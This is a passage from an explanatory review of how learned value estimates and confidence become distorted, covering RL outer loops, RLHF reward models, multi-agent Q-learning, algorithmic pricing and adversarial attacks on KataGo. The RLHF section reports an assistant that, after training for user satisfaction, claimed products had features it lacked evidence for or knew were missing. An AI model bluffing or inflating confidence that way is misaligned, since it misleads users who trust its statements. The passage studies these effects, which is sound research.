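In this experiment, selection kept a false prediction because it improved later performance, a step that standard value learning lacks. The prediction was not a strategic distortion, because the benefit came from a rule in the environment rather than another agent's reaction. But the outer loop, like TOP's bandit, would have responded the same way if the benefit had come from another agent.

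Krueger and colleagues also had agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The agents used a discount factor of γ = 0, so they were meant to ignore the later reward and defect. Population-based training often produced cooperation, and context swapping again reduced it. But with ten learners and copying after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

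Even ordinary Q-learning, with no outer loop, kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly observed the reward for cooperating after cooperation (0) and for defecting after defection (−0.5). It therefore valued the two moves almost equally, although defecting always gives 0.5 more reward at the current step. This error increased the agent's overall reward, but it arose from how the agent collected its data and was not selected for that benefit.

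In a third experiment, the simulated users of a news recommender changed their interests and their use of the service in response to what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions more accurate and also made the users change faster. The recommender influenced other agents, but this made its predictions more accurate, so it wasn't a strategic distortion either. Context swapping did not work well here, so it isn't a reliable control in every setting.

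An outer loop can also change the learning rule. *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018) describes one that adjusts a loss function using only the final returns of agents trained with it. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021), the search mutates the formula for the loss and scores each version by the rewards agents earn during training. It evaluated about 20,000 formulas in roughly three days. One successful result, DQNReg, was

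$$L = \big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2 + 0.1\,Q(s,a)$$

The second term penalises high estimates even when they are correct. Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives Q = y − 0.05, so each update moves Q toward a value 0.05 below the target. In a task that never ends, bootstrapping would compound this gap into an underestimate of 5 at γ = 0.99.

Co-Reyes and colleagues found that DQNReg's estimates stayed well below the optimal values, while its performance matched or exceeded that of DQN and Double DQN on almost all their small tasks. On the Atari game Road Runner, it scored 65,516, compared with 39,544 for DQN and 44,127 for Double DQN. Co-Reyes and colleagues compared the estimates with the optimal policy's returns, not the agent's own, so part of the gap may reflect an imperfect policy. But the formula itself also pushes the estimates too low. This may help because it lowers the value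 of continuing a task more than the value of finishing it, the reverse of what happened in roulette.

The search selected a rule with a built-in underestimate because agents using it got higher returns. There were no rivals whose behaviour the error could change. Selection on returns can therefore preserve an error that raises returns even when the error is not strategic.

Researchers could test for a strategic distortion by running three versions of the same outer loop, one with rivals that learn, one with rivals that never change, and one with learning rivals that move to a different agent before each round of selection. An error that benefits an agent by changing a particular rival's behaviour should become common only in the first version. Researchers would also need to compare the estimates with actual returns, because the outer loop might select agents that bluff even though their estimates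 are accurate. For a hyperparameter search or a learned rule, they should also measure the error in newly trained agents, because the search passes on settings or formulas, not estimates.

### When reward favours confident wording

In language models, by contrast, the training signal can reward overstatement directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly.

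In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers. The reward models they examined consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence version, even when people had rejected the answer. Language models also stated higher confidence after RLHF than before.

The bias persists in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including one that led a standard benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with such an expression, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

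The remedy is therefore to change the reward. Suppose a model's answer is right 70% of the time. If the reward rises with stated confidence whatever the outcome, the model should always claim 100%. If it instead loses the square of the difference between its stated confidence p and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), its expected loss is

$$0.7(1-p)^2 + 0.3p^2$$

If a model has a 0.7 chance of being right, its expected squared penalty is smallest when it states a confidence of p = 0.7, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of success. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses one to train models to express confidence. With the squared penalty alone, a model can avoid any penalty by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence, so the reward must also favour correct answers. *On the effectiveness of reward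 functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration, and describes others that favour underconfidence or overconfidence.

A better reward may not be enough if the model almost always states the same high confidence, because training then has few alternatives to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first teaching the model to use a wider range of confidence levels. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

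A model's stated confidence, however, may differ from any estimate inside the model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a language model trained to forecast events. When it stated a confidence of 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether each forecast was right. The probe's average calibration error was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for stated confidence.

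The probe does not prove that the model holds an accurate belief and misreports it. The probe was trained on correct and incorrect forecasts, so some of its calibration may come from that training. It was also no better than stated confidence at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, which suggests that in this model the two differed mainly in how they scaled confidence. The difference is clearer in some smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which probes could partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while stated confidence was close to useless.

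Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found parts of two small language models that raise stated confidence in wrong answers. Adjusting ten of these parts reduced the average calibration error on one set of questions from 49 to 11 percentage points in one model and from 57 to 2 in the other. This locates the inflated confidence in specific parts of the network but doesn't establish that reward caused it.

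*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the effect of reward easier to see by comparing a shopping assistant before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the user wanted, it claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing or unsuitable, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The paper estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice question. After RLHF, the model's claims depended much less on these beliefs.

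If that measure is sound, the assistant was closer to bluffing than to holding a strategically useful false belief. The same distinction applies to value estimates. Some RLHF methods train a critic to predict the reward model's score. If confident wording receives a higher score, a critic that predicts the higher score is correct. The language model can therefore overstate its confidence to users without overestimating its reward.

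## What do agents trained with or against others show?

A strategic distortion can arise only among agents that react to one another. Researchers have trained such agents in teams, in simulated markets and in board games. In teams, overestimation can be worse than for a single agent, but mostly for statistical reasons.

### Why teams can overestimate more

In a team, the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do, so the team has to estimate the value of joint actions, which combine one action from each agent. Three agents with five actions each have 5³ = 125 joint actions.

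Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, illustrate the effect with estimates drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so that every joint action is worth 0.5. With n agents and K actions each, the highest estimate averages

$$\frac{K^n}{K^n+1}$$

With five actions, this is 0.83 for one agent and 0.99 for three. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *QSIM* that if the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the bias for n agents with K actions each is at most σ√(2n ln K). Quadrupling the number of agents doubles this bound.

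Agents that learn at the same time also make each other's estimates out of date. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a formula for this, which for two agents is roughly

$$P_1(s'\mid s,a_1) = \sum_{a_2} P(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\,\pi_2(a_2\mid s)$$

The probability that the first agent's action a₁ leads to state s′ depends on the second agent's policy π₂, so it changes whenever the second agent learns. Suppose a cart has learned that the loading bay is worth 3.6 because a second cart always goes elsewhere. If the second cart starts using the bay and both get 1, the first cart's estimate is now 2.6 too high. If the second cart instead moves out of the way, old estimates become too low, but taking the maximum tends to select the estimates that are too high.

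*Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (Ackermann, Osa and colleagues, 2019) compared value estimates with actual returns for a multi-agent version of DDPG. The algorithm overestimated returns, especially early in training, though not in every run. The runs that overestimated ended with much worse policies. Relative overestimation did not differ significantly between smaller and larger teams. The formulas may exaggerate the effect of team size because they treat each joint action as a separate option with its own error, whereas a neural network's errors for similar joint actions are often similar.

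### When the team estimate explodes

QMIX, a popular algorithm for teams, avoids listing every joint action. Each agent has its own value estimates, and a mixing network combines them into one estimate for the team. The network can never lower the team estimate when an agent's estimate rises, so each agent can pick its own highest-rated action.

A mixing network that combines agents' value estimates into a team estimate also passes on their overestimates. If three agents each overestimate by 1 and the network adds their values, the team estimate is 3 too high. If it gives each value a weight of 2, the team estimate is 6 too high. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) describes how the error then accumulates over repeated updates.

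Pan and colleagues trained QMIX on a task in which three slow predators have to surround a faster prey. QMIX already used Double DQN's targets, but its value estimates still grew without limit and its performance collapsed. Clipped double Q-learning slowed the growth of the individual agents' estimates, but the mixing network amplified them more and more. When the researchers penalised this amplification, the individual estimates grew instead.

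Adding a penalty for the squared difference between the team estimate and the discounted return the team actually received stopped the growth. A similar penalty did not work when its reference value included one of the team's own later estimates. Replacing the maximum in the target with a weighted average removed the remaining overestimation.

### QSIM on StarCraft

Li and colleagues' QSIM also uses an average. It starts from the joint action that looks best and considers every alternative in which just one agent acts differently. With five agents and ten actions each, this means checking 50 combinations instead of 100,000. QSIM then averages their values, giving more weight to alternatives that are similar to the best-looking action. It measures similarity with a network trained to predict the agents' next observations, so actions count as similar if they have similar effects.

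A weighted average can't exceed the highest value, so QSIM's target is never above the usual one. It can be too low if the alternatives really are worse.

Li and colleagues tested QSIM on battles from the video game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit on one side. Throughout training, they measured the error as the team's value estimate minus the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. QMIX built up a substantial positive error, and adding QSIM kept the error consistently smaller. *QVMix and QVMix-Max* (2020) had also found QMIX's estimates too high in a similar StarCraft comparison.

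QSIM raised QMIX's median win rate on all eight maps in the main comparison, with five runs per map. The table shows five of those maps.

| Battle | QMIX | QMIX with QSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units against 5, two types | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| 8 against 9, one type | 69.4% | 96.6% |
| 10 against 11, one type | 76.0% | 97.9% |
| 10 against 12, three types | 38.3% | 75.6% |
| 8 against 9, two types | 15.0% | 57.1% |

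The gain was smaller in a newer version of the benchmark that randomises the units and their starting positions. Less overestimation probably explains part of the improvement, but averaging also makes the targets steadier. These battles can't show whether inflated estimates influence an opponent, because the enemy units follow the game's built-in rules and don't learn. The teammates learn from each other's behaviour, but the team won more often once its estimates were lower.

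### Optimism that a designer adds

In some cooperative tasks, designers deliberately make agents too optimistic. Suppose two carts can lift a crate together for a reward of 10 each. A cart that goes to the crate alone gets nothing, but either cart can instead collect a parcel worth 5. If the second cart is still exploring and goes to the crate on 30% of trips, the first cart earns an average of 3 by going there. An ordinary Q-learner therefore chooses the parcel. Its partner has the same problem, so both may end up with 5 when they could each get 10.

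This problem is harder to avoid when the partner is more erratic. In *The Price of Paranoia*, Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) analyse coordination games in which each agent's learning makes its behaviour noisy for the other. They find that agents using standard learning stop cooperating once this noise passes a threshold, even if cooperation is much better for both.

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Laëtitia Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, reduces the effect of bad results. It uses a normal step size α when the prediction error δ is positive and a smaller step size β when it is negative:

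$$Q \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q + \alpha\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0\\ Q + \beta\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0\end{cases}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the first cart's estimate for the crate settles at an average of

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5 \times 10}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 8.1$$

This is well above the parcel's 5, so the cart keeps going to the crate. The second cart now gets 10 almost every time it goes to the crate too, and it soon learns to go there regularly. The first cart's estimate then rises to about 10, which is correct.

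Lenient learners ignore many low rewards at first, when a bad result often means only that the partner was exploring. As an agent gains experience with an action, it ignores fewer of them, so it eventually learns from good and bad results alike.

This gradual change matters because an agent can't easily tell an uncoordinated partner from bad luck. If no partner were involved and a dock paid 2 or 6 with equal probability, the hysteretic cart's estimate would eventually average about 5.6, although the dock is worth only 4.

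The cart's estimate of 8.1 is close to a strategic distortion because it is false at first, it changes the partner's behaviour, and the cart gains from the change. But the estimate is optimistic because a designer made β smaller than α. It becomes true if the partner responds, but if the partner never did, the update would still hold it at 8.1 and the cart would lose 2 per trip by passing up the parcel. The case would be closer to strategic distortion if an outer loop tuned β to increase reward, because the loop could select the temporary error for its effect on the partner.

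### A bias in the choice rule

An agent can also favour cooperation without changing how it learns its estimates. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, studies players who update their Q-values in the ordinary way but choose the action that maximises

$$Q_i(a) + b_i\,G_i(a)$$

Here Qᵢ(a) is player i's estimate for action a, Gᵢ(a) specifies which actions the bias favours, and bᵢ sets the bias's strength. With bᵢ = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. Each player picks the strength that gives it the highest long-run payoff, given the other's choice. Compte compares this to a firm that tests two versions of its software and keeps the one that earns more.

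In Compte's main prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets −0.5 and the other gets 2.5. A player cooperates if Q(cooperate) + b is higher than Q(defect), apart from occasional random moves.

Ordinary Q-learners can get stuck defecting. A player who cooperates while the other defects gets −0.5, which seems to confirm that defection is better. The players usually escape only when both try cooperation at the same time. A small bias makes periods of mutual defection rarer and shorter. The table shows averages over 90 simulations of 10,000 rounds, all starting with estimates that favoured defection.

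| Bias of player 1 and player 2 | Payoff of player 1 | Payoff of player 2 | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 16% |
| 0.04 and 0 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 50% |
| 0.04 and 0.04 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 74% |
| 0.06 and 0.06 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 81% |
| 0.08 and 0 | 0.50 | 1.89 | 19% |

A player gains by adopting a bias of 0.04 even if the other player has none. A player whose bias is too strong can be exploited, as the last row shows. Among the five strengths Compte tested, from 0 to 0.08, there are two equilibria, one in which both players choose 0.04 and one in which both choose 0.06.

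The result depends on the setting. When Compte raised the payoff for cooperating alone from −0.5 to 0.5 and simulated 100,000 rounds, long phases of defection became rare and the only equilibrium was for players to have no bias. With slower learning, having no bias was one of several equilibria. But biases also sustained cooperation when each player's payoffs were independently random, a setting in which ordinary Q-learners mostly defected.

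Compte also simulated two firms that choose among seven prices from 1.4 to 2.0. If both charge 1.4, the competitive price, each earns 1.97. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.9 and earn 3.53 each. Ordinary Q-learners both charged 1.4 about 60% of the time and earned roughly 2.25 each. For the biased learners, G is the profit a firm would earn if its rival charged the same price. In equilibrium, both firms chose a bias of 0.03 and earned about 3.0 each. Later in the simulations, both most often charged 1.8.

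This bias is small. It adds 0.106 to the estimate for a price of 1.9 and 0.059 to the estimate for 1.4, so it changes the choice between the two prices only if their estimates differ by less than 0.047.

The strategic bias is in the policy and does not require a false value estimate. In the earlier two-firm example, a false belief about demand committed one firm to a high output. Compte's players instead commit themselves through their choice rule. The last of the six tests checks for this kind of alternative.

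The bias and the Q-values are not completely separate, because the policy determines which experiences are used to update the Q-values. Compte also remarks that Q-values can be wrong about the benefit of an action, and that the bias may then partly offset their errors. For example, after a long phase of defection, the estimate for cooperating reflects the reward for cooperating with a defector, not the chance of restarting cooperation. A bias towards cooperation can then improve the agent's choice without changing the estimate.

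### High prices: strategy or error?

Compte's ordinary Q-learners didn't remember past prices and never stopped exploring. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues simulated pairs of Q-learning firms that remembered the most recent prices and gradually stopped exploring. These firms ended up charging well above the competitive price without any added bias.

Economists disagree about whether this is collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion, in which firms reward each other for keeping prices high and punish each other for departing from them. Calvano and colleagues found what looked like punishment. When they forced one firm to undercut the other for one period, the rival cut its price too, and then both prices recovered.

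Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of firms. On average, prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, the one that maximises joint profit. A forced undercut again provoked a price cut in nearly every pair, and it was unprofitable in 92% of them. The researchers then stopped all learning and examined the finished policies:

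- **Price rises.** When they forced a firm to raise its price, the rival still cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, although a higher price is no threat to it.
- **Starting prices.** In 914 pairs, the firms returned to the same price or cycle of prices from every possible starting point. A return to high prices therefore doesn't show that the firms were responding to an undercut.
- **New partners.** When firms from different pairs met, prices fell to about 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price.
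- **Better responses.** The best possible policy against the partner's fixed policy would have raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average.

Calvano and colleagues tested an undercut that lasts one period before the firm returns to its old policy. The more profitable plans anticipate the rival's reaction and may keep deviating. As the firms explore less, they stop trying such plans. Many of their estimates for rarely visited prices are still at their initial values or based on a few observations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because the firms never discover the more profitable plans.

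Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that firms can settle permanently on a high price because they never learn that undercutting is profitable. Even if all estimates start at zero, there is a positive probability that the firms charge a high price throughout the exploration phase and so never discover this. The same mechanism can make the competitive price permanent. However, Chica and colleagues also identify sets of estimates that produce real punishment strategies.

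*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simpler pricing methods can raise prices through faulty estimates alone, without learned threats. By contrast, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an algorithm that, trained against itself, learns to punish a deviation for one period. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that algorithms more advanced than Q-learning sometimes reach high prices at which each firm's strategy is the best response to the other's. Learned punishment is therefore possible, but high prices alone are weak evidence of it. The practical importance of the Q-learning results is unclear, since *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

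If faulty estimates keep prices high, the two firms' errors together benefit both. But each firm gains from its rival's failure to undercut, and would itself earn more by undercutting, at least while the rival's policy stays fixed. If the rival kept learning, it might respond to undercutting with lower prices, so the error could be useful to the firm that makes it. Even then, the error would have survived because exploration ended, not because training selected it for its effect on the rival.

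### Confident in a losing position

In competitive games, an opponent can exploit a false estimate. Ackermann and colleagues compared their multi-agent DDPG with a version that uses clipped double Q-learning, in four tasks where a team faces an adversary. The clipped version did better in three tasks but worse in the fourth, where the team must keep changing a code that the adversary is trying to break. The researchers attribute the worse result to the method's delayed policy updates, which slow the team's adaptation. Longer delays helped the adversary in that task, so the result is not evidence that inflated estimates were useful.

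In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human player. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, even though the opponent loses to human amateurs. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the decisive loss.

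This overconfidence probably has a different cause from maximization bias. KataGo learns its forecasts from the results of games against itself, and they failed in a kind of position it had not learned to judge. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. None withstood newly trained opponents. The researchers consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. The false forecast gave KataGo no advantage over its opponent and left it open to defeat.

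### Has anyone found a strategic distortion?

No study appears to have found a strategic distortion inside a learned value function, but none of these experiments was designed to look for one. The StarCraft researchers compared estimates with returns but did not test whether the error depended on how other agents reacted. Compte and the researchers who studied pricing examined how agents influence each other, but measured payoffs and strategies rather than the gap between a firm's value estimates and its returns.
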